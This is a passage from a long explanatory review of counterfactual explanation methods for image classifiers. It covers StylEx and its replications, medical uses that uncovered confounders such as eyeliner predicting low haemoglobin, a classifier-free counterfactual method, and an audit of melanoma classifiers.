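| Perceived gender | stubble, moustache, lipstick, eyebrow thickness, nose width, eye make-up, bangs, raised eyebrows |
| Cats and dogs | open mouth, dropped or pointed ears, eye circumference, eye shape |
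| Healthy and sick leaves | base colour of the leaf, rotten tip, spots, blight at the bottom of the leaf |
| DME | exudates, cotton wool spots, haemorrhages, clustered exudates |
| Birds (Brewer's blackbird) | black belly, black upperparts, solid wing pattern |

AttFind, the search procedure that selects style coordinates, picked these attributes automatically, but the researchers chose which photographs to print. For each attribute, they looked for images on which the edit had a significant effect, so the published pictures show each attribute at its clearest.

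A reader can't tell from an attribute's name whether it raises or lowers the score for a species. One example is "grey belly & breast", which is listed for another bird, the yellow-bellied flycatcher.

The lists for leaves and retinas match known signs of disease. The retinal signs include exudates (fatty deposits that leak from damaged blood vessels), cotton wool spots (pale patches of swollen nerve fibres) and haemorrhages (bleeds). The match is encouraging, because an accurate classifier probably uses such signs, and AttFind had no list of symptoms. But the researchers already knew the signs and could recognise them in the images. They would have found it harder to name an attribute that no doctor had described, and a hidden bias may well be such an attribute.

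### Recognising and naming the attributes

For the first user study, the researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each question had four animations of an image changing. The two on the left showed the same attribute changing. On the right, one animation showed that attribute changing and the other showed a different one, and users picked the one that matched the left pair. Random guessing would give a score of about 0.5.

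The study used the top six coordinates for each of four classifiers. For comparison, it also used the top six that Wu and colleagues' method selects from an ordinary StyleGAN2. The scores are the share of correct answers:

| Classifier | Wu and colleagues | StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 0.783 | 0.96 |
| Perceived age | 0.85 | 0.983 |
| Healthy and sick leaves | 0.91 | 0.916 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.65 | 0.933 |

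Ten users answered each sample question in the supplement. If there was one question per attribute, each score comes from about 60 answers. For perceived age, users would then have given 59 correct answers with StylEx and 51 with the other method. For cats and dogs, they would have given 56 and 39, and 39 is not far above the 30 expected from guessing. The two methods scored almost the same on leaves.

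Users could do this task without understanding the edit. Someone who sees movement around the eyes on the left only has to find movement around the eyes on the right. Users could therefore score highly even if none of them could say whether the eyes had grown, darkened or gained make-up.

In the second study, a different group of people watched four animations of a single coordinate and described the most prominent change in one to four words. The researchers ran it only for faces and for cats and dogs, where people without special training were likely to choose similar words. Every description shared a word for all but one of the StylEx coordinates, compared with fewer than half of the coordinates from Wu and colleagues' method. Only two StylEx coordinates had the same most common word.

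The sample answers in the supplement show that people can use the same word for different changes. All six users wrote "glasses" or "eyeglasses" for an age coordinate that the researchers call "Add/Remove Glasses", but five described a change in the size of the glasses and none mentioned glasses appearing or disappearing. All five users wrote "ears" for a cat coordinate, but they variously described the ears as getting longer, getting bigger, puffing up, moving or pricking up. Users agreed more on which part of the face changed than on how it changed. A heatmap over the ears would also have led people to say "ears". The animations show more than a heatmap does, but counting shared words doesn't measure how much more people learned from them.

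Van de Geijn and colleagues repeated both studies in 2022, with 30 users in each. In the matching task, users scored 0.94 for perceived gender and 0.978 for perceived age, close to the original 0.96 and 0.983. The age animations came from the original supplement, so the age score confirms only how people see the original researchers' images, not whether others could produce such images. The replicators write that the gender animations came from their own rebuilt model, which seems to conflict with their statement that Google had released a trained model only for age.

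Users agreed less in the replicators' naming study than in the original. About 90% chose the same word for glasses, eyebrows, moustaches and cats' ears, but for two of the seven face coordinates, fewer than half chose any one word. One of these coordinates changed the teeth, which only 30% mentioned. For the other, 37% used "bright", 30% "skin" and 27% "light". The replicators call this attribute skin colour. It is probably what the original researchers call "skin pigmentation", which is first in the list for perceived age.

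Those words could describe paler skin or a more brightly lit photograph. If the classifier relies on skin colour to estimate age, it may make systematic errors for some ethnic groups. Errors caused by lighting would instead depend on how the photograph was taken, and would need a different remedy. The coordinate may also change both skin colour and lighting. Brightening whole photographs in editing software, without the generator, would show how much lighting contributes.

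### How often the edits change the label

Lang and colleagues also measured the flip rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes after the edit. They used 1,000 random images and edited up to ten attributes in each. They tested six of the classifiers, excluding the bird classifier.

The comparison covered three methods. Wu and colleagues' method finds the coordinates in an ordinary StyleGAN2 whose values differ most between the classes. The second method runs AttFind on an ordinary StyleGAN2, and the third, full StylEx, runs AttFind on a generator trained with the classifier.

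| Classifier | Full StylEx | AttFind, ordinary generator | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DME | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Healthy and sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Wild cats | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Cats and dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |

Wu and colleagues did not design their method to explain classifiers, as the paper acknowledges, so it is a weak competitor. Its low flip rates still show that a coordinate can differ between two classes of photographs, and be easy for people to recognise, without having much effect on the classifier that separates them. The leaf coordinates it selected were about as easy to recognise as those from StylEx (0.91 and 0.916), but they flipped 14.6% of the labels, compared with 91.2% for StylEx.

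On faces, almost all of the improvement comes from AttFind. Training the generator with the classifier adds 0.5 percentage points for gender and 0.9 for age. These gains are five and nine images in 1,000 and could be due to chance. An ordinary StyleGAN2 already generates glasses, beards and white hair, so AttFind can find them there. One ordinary generator might therefore be enough to examine several face classifiers. But if it missed a small detail, the flip rate might not reveal this, because the other attributes may flip the label without it.

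On retinas, edits flipped labels only when the generator was trained with the classifier. The ordinary generator drew only healthy retinas, so both methods that used it scored 0%. The paper gives a similar explanation for the rise on leaves, where signs of disease are subtle and occupy small areas, so a generator trained without the classifier is likely to miss them. The ordinary leaf generator must still have captured some of what the classifier uses, since its edits flipped 58.2% of the labels. The rise was larger on wild cats, from 18.9% to 66.7%, perhaps because the species differ in fine coat markings.

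The 100% flip rate on retinal images calls for some caution, because the paper reports no user study for them and faint adversarial patterns could have caused some of the flips. The paper's images do show exudates and bleeding, but they could also contain invisible changes, and the flip rate counts flips caused by either.

Cats and dogs have the lowest flip rate, which the researchers attribute to the large visual differences between them. Suppose a classifier gives "cat" a lead of 12 logits over "dog", and each edit reduces the lead by 0.5. Ten edits would reduce the lead to 7 but leave the label unchanged. The label would change at the 25th edit. In the paper, 40 attributes were enough to flip 94% of the images.

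A low flip rate can therefore mean that a classifier uses many attributes, each with a modest effect, so the flip rate is a poor measure for finding biases. A spurious attribute that shifts the logit by one could decide the label of every borderline photograph without changing the label of any clear one. Lang and colleagues' own selection procedure uses changes in the logit, which would show such an effect.

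### Rebuilding StylEx

Google released one trained model, for perceived age, and a notebook that runs AttFind. When the software index Ecosyste.ms checked the repository in May 2024, the code had not changed since 25 August 2021, the day the repository was created. Van de Geijn and colleagues report that the training code, the architecture, the settings, the labels for the faces and a full description of the training procedure were missing. Lang answered many of their questions but could not share the training code because it depended on Google's internal software.

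The replicators worked out the architecture from the released model and rebuilt it in PyTorch, a different framework, using the same trained weights. They ran AttFind on 250 encoded faces and found the same top four attributes for perceived age. This confirms that the notebook and the rebuilt model work as described, but it is weak evidence for the method, since the same search on the same weights should give the same answer. One face had a probability of 17% in the paper but 39% in both their version and Google's notebook.

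They also tried a stronger test, training a new generator, but had less success. They used handwritten 8s and 9s at 32 by 32 pixels and trained for 50,000 steps, about nine hours on one graphics processor (GPU). The original model was trained for 250,000 steps on faces at 256 by 256 pixels. The reconstruction error tended to stay high for a long time and then drop suddenly, and in some runs it never dropped. Of the two training procedures Lang described, only the one without random inputs produced a working model.

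Even the successful run that the replicators illustrate did not test the central idea that training with a classifier produces better attributes, which is the claim behind the large gains on leaves and retinas. The classifier in that run labeled every image "8", so it gave the generator no information about the difference between the digits. The replicators write that they had effectively trained without a classifier. They also ran out of time to apply AttFind to the result, so they could not check its attributes.

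Training StylEx took about a week on eight GPUs, according to the original researchers. Because the training loss includes the classifier, each new classifier needs its own generator, even if the photographs stay the same. Checking whether a retrained classifier has lost a bias could therefore take another week of training, unless the old generator can still produce every feature the new classifier uses.

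Van der Vleuten, Radusinović and colleagues (2022) published a separate replication under the same title, *[Re] Explaining in Style*. They also wrote their own training code and trained new models on three datasets at reduced resolution. In a study with 54 users, people could identify the attributes "to a certain degree" and tell them apart. The replicators got a flip rate within 1% of the published figure with the released Google model, but significantly lower rates with their own models. They caution against a direct comparison because their images were smaller and of poorer quality than the originals. The lower rates could come from the image quality or from settings missing from the original paper.

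They also measured how the images changed as the number of edited attributes grew, which the original paper does not report. Their measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), passes real and generated images through a standard network and compares the statistics of its internal features:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average features of the real and generated images, and $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ describe how the features vary together. A higher FID means the generated images are less like the real ones as a group. FID rose steadily with each additional attribute, which the replicators interpreted as a decline in image quality.

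They also point to unlikely combinations of attributes, such as a young boy with lipstick. Such an image can be sharp and believable and still raise the FID, because the real photographs contain few like it. People looking for a bias also need unlikely combinations. Sagawa and colleagues exposed the bias in their bird classifiers with waterbirds on land, which were rare in the training images. A rising FID alone therefore can't show whether the images are becoming damaged or only more unusual, which is harmless or even useful.

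It is easy to check by eye whether a single edit has damaged an image. This is much harder with 40 edits, as on the cats and dogs, and the classifier may be responding to accumulated damage instead of to ears and mouths. Lang and colleagues report the 94% flip rate without any measure of the edited images' quality.

Other groups have also rebuilt StylEx. CAMP-eXplain-AI's *CheXplaining in Style* (2022) includes another PyTorch version and applies it to chest X-rays.

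### From an attribute to a bias

People who recognise an attribute can see the edit, and if the edit flips the label, the classifier responds to that attribute. Showing that this response is a bias also requires looking at the training data and deciding what the classifier should use. For example, glasses are among the attributes StylEx found for perceived age. Selvaraju and colleagues counted the men and women in their pictures of doctors and nurses, and a similar count could show how often the people labelled "old" and "young" wear glasses. Testing the classifier on young people with glasses and old people without them would then show how many mistakes result. Lang and colleagues report neither a count nor a test of this kind for any of their face attributes.

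Other researchers can't easily check StylEx's age and gender results on faces. The faces come from FFHQ, a public collection of 70,000 photographs that has no official labels for age or gender. Lang and colleagues did not publish the labels they used, and van de Geijn and colleagues could not tell whether the labels came from inside Google or from an unofficial source.

The classifier predicts perceived age, so it also matters how the annotators chose the labels. If they tended to overestimate the age of people with glasses, a classifier that does the same is predicting its labels correctly, and the bias began with the annotators. If glasses were more common among the older people in the photographs, the classifier may have learned a correlation that also exists outside the collection, since older people more often need glasses. Adding glasses to a face would raise the "old" score in either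 case.

The classifier for cats and dogs offers a better candidate for a hidden bias. An open mouth comes first on its list, ahead of the ears and eyes, although cats can open their mouths too. Dogs often pant, so photographs of dogs probably show more open mouths, and the classifier may have learned to treat an open mouth as a sign of a dog. *Explaining in Style* presents the open mouth as a property that affects how cats and dogs are perceived, but does not consider whether it is a bias.

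Someone could check this quickly by counting the open mouths in the training photographs and comparing the classifier's accuracy on cats with open and closed mouths. StylEx would also be useful on misclassified images, and van de Geijn and colleagues point out that the original paper shows none. If the classifier labels a yawning cat as a dog, and closing the cat's mouth in the image changes the label to "cat", the open mouth probably contributed to the mistake.

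## StylEx on eye photographs and chest X-rays

Medical images are a harder test for StylEx than photographs of pets. Anyone can recognise an open mouth in an edited photograph of a cat and judge whether it should count as a sign of a dog. But some medical classifiers predict things about patients that doctors can't read from the same images, such as blood sugar from a photograph of the front of the eye, so nobody knows in advance which attributes to expect. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2024) applied StylEx to eight medical classifiers, only some of which do tasks that doctors can also do from the image.

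The researchers, most of them at Google, first trained a classifier and tested it on images not used in training. They then trained StylEx on the classifier's training images, keeping the classifier fixed, and searched for the style coordinates that most affected the classifier's prediction. Finally, a panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists watched animations of the selected attributes and discussed what each one showed and why it might help the classifier.

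### Eight tasks and three kinds of image

| Prediction | Kind of image | Patients | Images | Positive in training data | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cataract | front of the eye | 49,025 | 151,267 | 4.5% | 0.873 |
| HbA1c of 9% or more | front of the eye | same | same | 27.3% | 0.702 |
| Haemoglobin below 11 g/dL | front of the eye | same | same | 7.6% | 0.791 |
| Male sex | retina | 62,631 | 119,092 | 45.7% | 0.939 |
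| Smoker | retina | same | same | 8.5% | 0.708 |
| High systolic blood pressure | retina | same | same | 41.4% | 0.778 |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | chest X-ray | 228,108 | 282,604 | 32.4% | 0.969 |
| Black race | chest X-ray | 47,621 | 162,639 | 18.6% | 0.961 |

Haemoglobin carries oxygen in the blood, and a low level means anaemia. HbA1c is the share of haemoglobin with sugar attached, which reflects average blood sugar over the past few months. The photographs of the front of the eye came from a screening programme in Los Angeles for people with diabetes, most of them uninsured or on low incomes. The retinal photographs came from UK Biobank, a study of volunteers aged 40 to 69. The X-rays for the abnormality task came from India and the United States. Those for the race task came from the critical care units of a Boston hospital, where patients reported their race at admission.

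The researchers meant to use only classifiers with an AUC of about 0.8 or more, reasoning that these must have learned something relevant to the task. Four of the eight classifiers fall below 0.8, and the ones for HbA1c and smoking are well below it. StylEx can still show what affects a weak classifier's score, but the attributes it finds are less promising as clues about disease.

Most of the classifiers also predicted the patient's sex and whether the patient was over 60, so the researchers could check whether an edit that changed the main prediction changed these too. The sex classifier's only extra prediction was age, and the abnormality classifier had no extra predictions.

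### Which attributes reached the panel

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) give the selection rule in the supplement to the preprint of the same title. The generator had 5,952 style coordinates. The researchers dropped the 2,048 in its first two layers, which tended to make coarse and often unrealistic changes. They raised and lowered each remaining coordinate by four standard deviations on 1,000 images, 500 from each class, and counted the images whose prediction changed by more than 0.15.

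A coordinate passed if the share of such images was above a cut-off in both classes, or above twice the cut-off in at least one. Also, if raising the coordinate made one label more likely, lowering it had to make the other more likely. The cut-off was usually around 10%, but the researchers adjusted it by hand for each classifier, aiming for about ten attributes, and between three and nine passed.

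AttFind, the search in the original StylEx, removes images that an earlier coordinate has already explained, but this rule keeps all 1,000 images for every coordinate. A spurious attribute therefore can't drop off the list just because a legitimate one affects the same images. However, the rule measures changes in the prediction instead of the logit. If the prediction is a probability, moving it from 0.50 to 0.65 takes a change of about 0.6 in the gap between the logits, while moving it from 0.02 to 0.17 takes about 2.3. The rule therefore favours attributes that affect borderline images.

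The panel examined 15 of the 42 attributes that passed. Because time was short, one expert for each kind of image chose which attributes to discuss, based partly on whether the change looked physiologically plausible. This criterion could miss biases, because a classifier may depend on an incidental detail of how somebody took the photograph, which need not look plausible to a doctor. Some of the 27 skipped attributes could be of this kind.

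The panel had seven members for the X-rays and eight for the eye photographs. The doctors described each attribute first, and the social scientists then added comments with the doctors' notes in view. Everyone reviewed all the notes alone before the group discussion. Having the doctors go first helped people without medical training understand the images, but it also meant that they started from the doctors' interpretation. Six of the paper's authors took part in the sessions, so the panel was not an independent check on the method. *Interdisciplinary Expertise to Advance Equitable Explainable AI* (2024) presents this kind of review as a general framework and argues that knowledge of social epidemiology, the study of how social conditions affect health, leads to more accurate interpretations.

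### Signs that doctors already knew

In a blog post, Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024) describe three positive controls, known attributes that a working method should find. For cataract, StylEx found opaque spokes running from the edge of the lens towards its centre. For smoking, it found wider veins in the retina. For abnormal chest X-rays, it found an enlarged left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber.

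The spokes are a type of cataract, so an accurate cataract classifier would almost have to use them. Finding them mainly shows that the generator can draw a fine medical detail and that the search can pick it out. The veins are a more demanding control, because the width of the retinal veins is not part of the definition of a smoker, although earlier research had linked the two. The classifier learned from the photographs and from labels such as smoking status, age, sex and blood pressure, without any measurements of the veins.

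The controls don't show how many signs StylEx misses. Measuring that would require comparing the signs StylEx found with a full list of the signs each classifier relies on, and for most of these tasks nobody knows that list. The experiments in a later section, which use deliberately planted biases, are therefore a better test.

In the retinal photographs, StylEx also found that more visible vessels in the choroid, the layer behind the retina, made the classifier more likely to predict that the patient was male. Earlier studies suggested the reverse. The panel suspected that men and women in this dataset differed in short-sightedness or retinal pigmentation.

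### Eyeliner and haemoglobin

The panel examined two attributes that raised the prediction of low haemoglobin. The first, a known sign of anaemia, was less prominent blood vessels in the conjunctiva, the membrane that covers the white of the eye. The second was thicker and denser eyeliner on the upper lid.

The engineers had described this attribute as eye make-up. The medical experts suggested that make-up may act as a sign of sex, because women wear it more often than men and tend to have lower haemoglobin. The classifier also predicted sex, and the same edit raised its prediction that the patient was female, which fits this explanation. The experts added that age might be involved too, and asked whether the effect would be the same on darker skin or with other colours of eyeliner.

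An invented example shows how eyeliner could predict low haemoglobin even if neither affects the other. In a group of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, 12% of the women and 4% of the men have low haemoglobin. 400 of the women wear eyeliner, regardless of their haemoglobin, and none of the men do. Among the 400 people with eyeliner, 12% have low haemoglobin. Among the other 1,600, 72 women and 40 men have it, which is 7%. Sex is a confounder here, so a classifier given only photographs of eyes can improve its predictions by using eyeliner, even though eyeliner doesn't predict low haemoglobin among women alone.

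A classifier like this could do harm in a clinic because it would tend to give anaemic men, and anaemic women without make-up, scores that are too low. A woman could also change her score by removing her make-up. If sex is useful for the prediction, the clinic can take it from the patient's record. Lang and colleagues write that developers would need to address the confounding before considering such a model for use. They also suggest asking patients to remove make-up before the photograph, but note that patients may not want to.

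Sex is a likely explanation, but the researchers report no comparison of women with and without eyeliner that would test it. The edit might also change other features, such as lash length. Someone could check this by drawing eyeliner on real photographs of men and women.

Even so, this is evidence that StylEx can reveal a bias nobody suspected, and better evidence than the finding about cats' open mouths. Lang and Cole-Lewis call the result surprising but "retrospectively obvious". A heatmap would at best have highlighted the eyelid, but the edited images show a darker line that people can recognise as make-up.

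### Pale eyelid margins and blood sugar

For HbA1c, one attribute was the colour of the eyelid margin, the edge of the lid where the lashes grow. A paler margin made the classifier more likely to predict high HbA1c. The panel suggested a link to the meibomian glands, which lie along this edge and produce oil for the tears. Disease of these glands is more common in people with diabetes. Lang and Cole-Lewis present the finding as a possible new signal.

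There are several reasons for caution. Everyone in the dataset had diabetes, so the classifier was distinguishing people with very high blood sugar from those with better control, not diabetics from healthy people. A higher rate of gland disease among diabetics in general doesn't explain that difference. The classifier's AUC of 0.702 was the lowest of the eight. The panel listed other possible causes of the pale margin, including medication, irritants, hygiene and make-up. Make-up is a serious candidate because the eyeliner finding came from the same collection of photographs.

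The panel's other attribute for this classifier, the corneal arcus, shows how a plausible explanation can mislead. The corneal arcus is a pale ring at the edge of the cornea that becomes more common with age. The medical experts first saw it without knowing which way it affected the prediction. They associated a thicker ring with age, and age with worse control of diabetes, so they expected a thicker ring to raise the predicted HbA1c, but it lowered the prediction.

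Researchers who knew the dataset helped find another explanation. The screening programme refers patients with serious diabetic eye disease to other clinics, so the older patients who remain tend to be healthier. Lang and colleagues' plots of HbA1c and rates of eye disease against age supported this explanation. If it is right, the classifier learned a correlation that comes from the programme's referrals and may not hold elsewhere.

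Nobody has checked the explanation for the pale eyelids in a comparable way. An ophthalmologist could grade the colour of the eyelid margin in unedited photographs without seeing the blood tests, then compare the grades with HbA1c among patients of the same age and sex. This would show whether the link exists in the patients, without relying on the generator or the classifier. Lang and colleagues write that the finding does not justify using the colour alone as a screening tool.

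### Collarbones and race

Technicians take chest X-rays in two main ways. When a patient can stand, the beam usually enters through the back. For patients in bed, technicians use a portable machine, and the beam enters through the front. Bedside images vary more in quality, and the collarbones usually appear higher relative to the tops of the lungs.

This difference may explain why the abnormality classifier gave darker images a higher score. Patients in bed are usually sicker, and their X-rays are more often overexposed, which makes them darker. (The results section calls the darker images overexposed, but the abstract refers to underexposure, perhaps because an ordinary photograph gets darker with less exposure.) Lang and colleagues suggest training separate classifiers for standing and bedside X-rays.

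When the collarbones appeared higher in the X-ray, the race classifier was less likely to predict that the patient was Black. This surprised the panel. Black patients in the United States are hospitalised at higher rates, so the panel expected them to have more bedside X-rays, in which the collarbones appear higher.

The researchers then counted the two types of X-ray in the Boston data. Bedside images made up 75.9% of the X-rays for White patients, 72.1% for Asian patients, 68.9% for Black patients and 66.1% for Hispanic patients. A bedside image in this collection was therefore slightly less likely than the other type to show a Black patient, which matches the direction of the attribute.

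This difference can explain only a little of the classifier's accuracy. According to the same counts, Black patients make up 15.3% of the bedside images and 19.8% of the standing ones. A rule that used only the type of X-ray would have an AUC of about 0.53, compared with 0.961 for the classifier.

The counts also don't prove that the type of X-ray is why the collarbones matter. The panel considered a curved upper spine as another explanation, but that would predict the opposite effect. Training a classifier only on standing X-rays would be a better test. If higher collarbones still lowered the prediction, the type of X-ray could not be the reason.

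The panel discussed two other attributes of this classifier. More visible bones made it more likely to predict that the patient was Black, and larger upper lungs made it less likely. Some studies report differences in average bone density between racial groups, but the panel would not conclude that the cause was biological, since nutrition, environment and other unmeasured factors could affect bones. The panel considered lung size a likely confounder, partly because unequal screening for lung disease makes recorded rates of the disease unreliable.

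### How can a classifier predict race from an X-ray?

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) had tried to answer this question in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, and the race classifier in the StylEx study follows a similar method. They trained networks on three large collections of chest X-rays to predict patients' self-reported race. When they tested each network on the other two collections, the AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.98, depending on the racial group. Networks also predicted race from chest CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the hand and neck. Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from such images.

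The researchers tested several simple explanations. First, they tried to predict race from other information about the patients, without the images:

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | up to 0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body size together | up to 0.65 |

All of these are far below the results from chest X-rays. Breast density and age also predicted race less well than the mammograms, which gave 0.81. The networks predicted race about equally well among patients whose X-rays showed no disease.

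They then degraded the images. To test whether the networks relied on bone density, they limited the brightness of the brightest pixels, where bone appears, and the AUC for Black patients stayed around 0.95. It also stayed above 0.95 when they reduced the images to 160 by 160 pixels. In most cases, a network given one ninth of the image was almost as accurate as one given the whole image. A network could even predict race well from images filtered down to fine texture, which the radiologists on the team could no longer recognise as X-rays. Networks trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of machine could still predict race.

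These tests make it unlikely that any one factor explains the whole result. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that several factors together might explain part of it. They also report an AUC of only 0.75 for a model trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases. The AUC may be lower because balancing the data left fewer images for training, or because disease matters more than the other tests suggest.

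They also assume that two of the collections used the same imaging procedures regardless of race. In one of these, the Boston collection, Lang and colleagues later found that the share of bedside images differed by race. The AUC of about 0.53 suggests that this particular difference has little effect, but the difference does show that the procedures were not independent of race.

In the StylEx results, more visible bones affected a race classifier's output, while Gichoya and colleagues found that networks could predict race almost as well with the bones obscured. Both results can be true, because a classifier may use a feature it doesn't need. If information about race is spread across the whole image, a search for single style coordinates will find only the parts that form a visible attribute. The three attributes that the panel discussed may therefore be a small part of what the classifier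 uses.

The study also doesn't show that diagnostic classifiers use race. Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to predict race, which proves that the images contain that information. Zech and colleagues similarly trained a network to identify the hospital, but they needed a separate experiment to show that their pneumonia network used that information.

### Why an attribute and a label go together

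When StylEx thickens the eyeliner in an image and the predicted probability of low haemoglobin rises, the edit caused the rise. But because the edit changes only the image, it can't show why eyeliner and low haemoglobin go together in the data. The reason might be sex, age, the way the clinic selects patients, or chance. Any of these could have produced the same classifier, which would respond to the edit in the same way. Finding the reason requires information about the patients and how the clinic collected the data.

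Lang and colleagues write that they did not design their method to assess causality, and they present the panel's explanations as hypotheses. The "average causal effect" in *Explaining in Style* is consistent with this because it refers to the effect of an edit on the classifier.

Lang and Cole-Lewis list the four categories that the panel used for the associations:

1. The association is already known.
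2. The association is known in the clinical literature but could merit further statistical study.
3. The association is new and needs further investigation.
4. Confounding or another bias is very likely, and further investigation is strongly advisable.

The enlarged left ventricle fits the first category, the pale eyelid margin fits the third, and eyeliner and collarbones fit the fourth. The third and fourth are hard to tell apart because the distinction depends on whether anyone on the panel can think of a confounder. If the generator had drawn the eyeliner as a vague darkening along the lashes, the panel might have taken it for a new sign of anaemia.

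Attributes in the first category can also reflect a bias. On chest X-rays, a wider space between the lungs is a known sign of an enlarged aorta, but a bedside X-ray can exaggerate the width. The panel thought a bedside effect unlikely because the heart did not grow along with the space in the edited images. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the style coordinate shows everything that usually changes in a bedside image. StylEx looks for coordinates that change one thing at a time, so a different coordinate may control the heart's size.

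### Counterfactual images without a classifier

*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) argues that relying on a classifier may hinder efforts to learn how a disease changes an image. A method guided by a classifier tends to produce whatever changes the classifier's output, including spurious features, even if those changes don't reflect the real differences between patients and healthy people. He and Gori therefore generate counterfactual images from two sets of images, such as healthy brains and brains with tumours, without a classifier.

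Their method uses a StyleGAN2 generator $G$ and an encoder that turns each image into a list of numbers $w$. A further network splits $w$ into a common part $c$, for what the two sets share, and a salient part $s$, for what is specific to one set. For an image $x$ from the first set and an image $y$ from the second, the split and the edit are:

$$w_x \approx c_x+s_x,\qquad w_y \approx c_y+s_y,\qquad x_{\text{edited}}=G(c_x+s_y)$$

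The edited image keeps the common part of $x$ and takes the salient part of $y$. If $x$ shows a healthy brain and $y$ shows a brain with a tumour, the result should show the first brain with a tumour like the second one's.

Training must keep the split from being arbitrary. One penalty applies when the two parts don't add up to the original list, and another when the part reserved for one set responds to images from the other. A discriminator is trained to predict from $c$ which set an image came from, and two more networks are trained to predict $s$ from $c$. The splitting network is trained to make these predictions difficult. A second stage of training restores fine details in the edited images.

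He and Gori tested the method on brain scans, blood cells and cross-sectional scans of the retina. They used a classifier only to check the results. On the brain scans, the classifier gave the intended label to 95.3% of the images with an added tumour and 91.4% of those with a tumour removed. The best competing method for adding tumours, a diffusion-based method guided by a classifier, reached 97.7% and 89.5%. The new method took about 0.25 seconds per image, compared with at least 16 seconds for the diffusion-based counterfactual methods.

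Even without a classifier, the method can pick up biases in the data. If a different machine had produced the tumour scans, the look of its images would also be specific to those scans, and the method could transfer it together with the tumour. With the Los Angeles photographs, it could add eyeliner when asked to show low haemoglobin. He and Gori acknowledge that their method can't discover causes, and that without strong assumptions it isn't guaranteed to find the true underlying factors.

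Someone auditing a classifier needs the dependence that He and Gori want to remove. In the PASCAL VOC photographs, one classifier relied on the copyright tag and another barely responded to it. A method that uses only the photographs would produce the same edited images for both, so it could not show which classifier had the bias. Without edits that depend on the classifier, an auditor would at least need to measure how the classifier responds to each edit.

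An auditor could still use He and Gori's method alongside StylEx to find possible differences between two sets of images, then test whether the classifier responds to them. This might reveal attributes that StylEx misses. However, the method exchanges the whole salient part at once, so the auditor would still have to separate the eyeliner from everything else that changed.

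## An audit of five melanoma classifiers

When an edit changes many things in an image at once, as He and Gori's does, someone has to work out which changes matter. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) did this on a large scale in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, which *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published in revised form later that year. They examined five classifiers for melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer. Two of the five were phone apps that anyone could install. They edited photographs of skin until a classifier changed its answer, and two dermatologists wrote down every difference they could see.

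Melanoma is hard to study with heatmaps because its signs, such as uneven colour and irregular patterns of pigment, overlap on the same small patch of skin. DeGrave and colleagues tried three kinds, including Grad-CAM, and could conclude only that the classifier might be focusing on the lesion. The results were not fully consistent even on that. Su-In Lee, who co-led the study, says in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* that heatmaps are good enough for many purposes but can't capture differences in texture and tone.

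### The classifiers and their accuracy

| Classifier | Origin | Design | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | reconstruction of a well-known academic classifier from 2017 | Inception-V3 | dermoscopic and clinical |
| ModelDerm 2018 | academic; a later version has approval for use in Europe | ResNet-152 | clinical |
| Scanoma | phone app | similar to MnasNet | unpublished |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) | phone app | MobileNetV1 | unpublished |
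| SIIM-ISIC | smaller rebuild of the winner of a 2020 competition | three EfficientNets | dermoscopic |

Doctors take dermoscopic images through an instrument that magnifies the skin and shows its deeper layers. Clinical images come from an ordinary camera.

As with StylEx, the researchers needed access to each classifier's parameters to train the image generator. For the two apps, they extracted the networks from the Android installation files and rebuilt them in PyTorch. They could do this only because both apps run their classifiers on the phone instead of sending the photograph to a server. The developers of several other prominent classifiers declined to share theirs, and ModelDerm's developers would not release the latest version because they planned to sell it. The audit therefore covers an older version of ModelDerm than the one approved in Europe.

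The SIIM-ISIC classifier is also a stand-in for the original, which was the competition's winning entry. The original combined 90 networks and ran each on eight flipped or rotated copies of the image, for 720 evaluations per prediction. DeGrave and colleagues trained only three networks, using the original's data and settings, and still ran each on eight copies. Their version had an AUC of 0.966 in cross-validation, compared with 0.985 for the original.

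They used three sets of images, which they limited to melanomas and harmless lesions that resemble them, such as moles:

- ISIC 2019 has 20,260 dermoscopic images, mostly of light skin. Laboratory examination of tissue confirmed the diagnosis for 13,072 of them.
- Fitzpatrick17k has 889 clinical images from online atlases. It covers a wider range of skin tones, but its diagnoses are less reliable.
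- DDI has 282 clinical images from Stanford's clinics, with diverse skin tones and a laboratory diagnosis for every lesion. It became public only after the researchers had obtained the five classifiers, so none of them could have trained on it.

The preprint plots the AUCs as bars without printing their values, and describes them as variable and often low. ModelDerm did worst on the dermoscopic images, a type it had never trained on. SIIM-ISIC had trained on no clinical images, yet it did better on them than the other four. No classifier performed satisfactorily on DDI, and at least one AUC was below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. DDI may be an unusually hard test, because doctors tend to take tissue samples from lesions they are unsure about, though a person deciding whether to see a doctor about a mole may well be unsure too.

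### A series of images from benign to malignant

The generator follows a method called Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, which Singla, Pollack and colleagues introduced in 2020. It takes a photograph and a target score, and produces a version of the photograph that should get that score from the classifier. Raising the target score in steps produces a series of images that the classifier rates as increasingly malignant.

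DeGrave and colleagues divided the classifier's scores, which run from 0 to 1, into ten equal ranges numbered from 0 to 9. If $f$ is the classifier, $G$ the generator, $x$ the photograph and $c$ the number of the target range, training pushes the generator towards two results:

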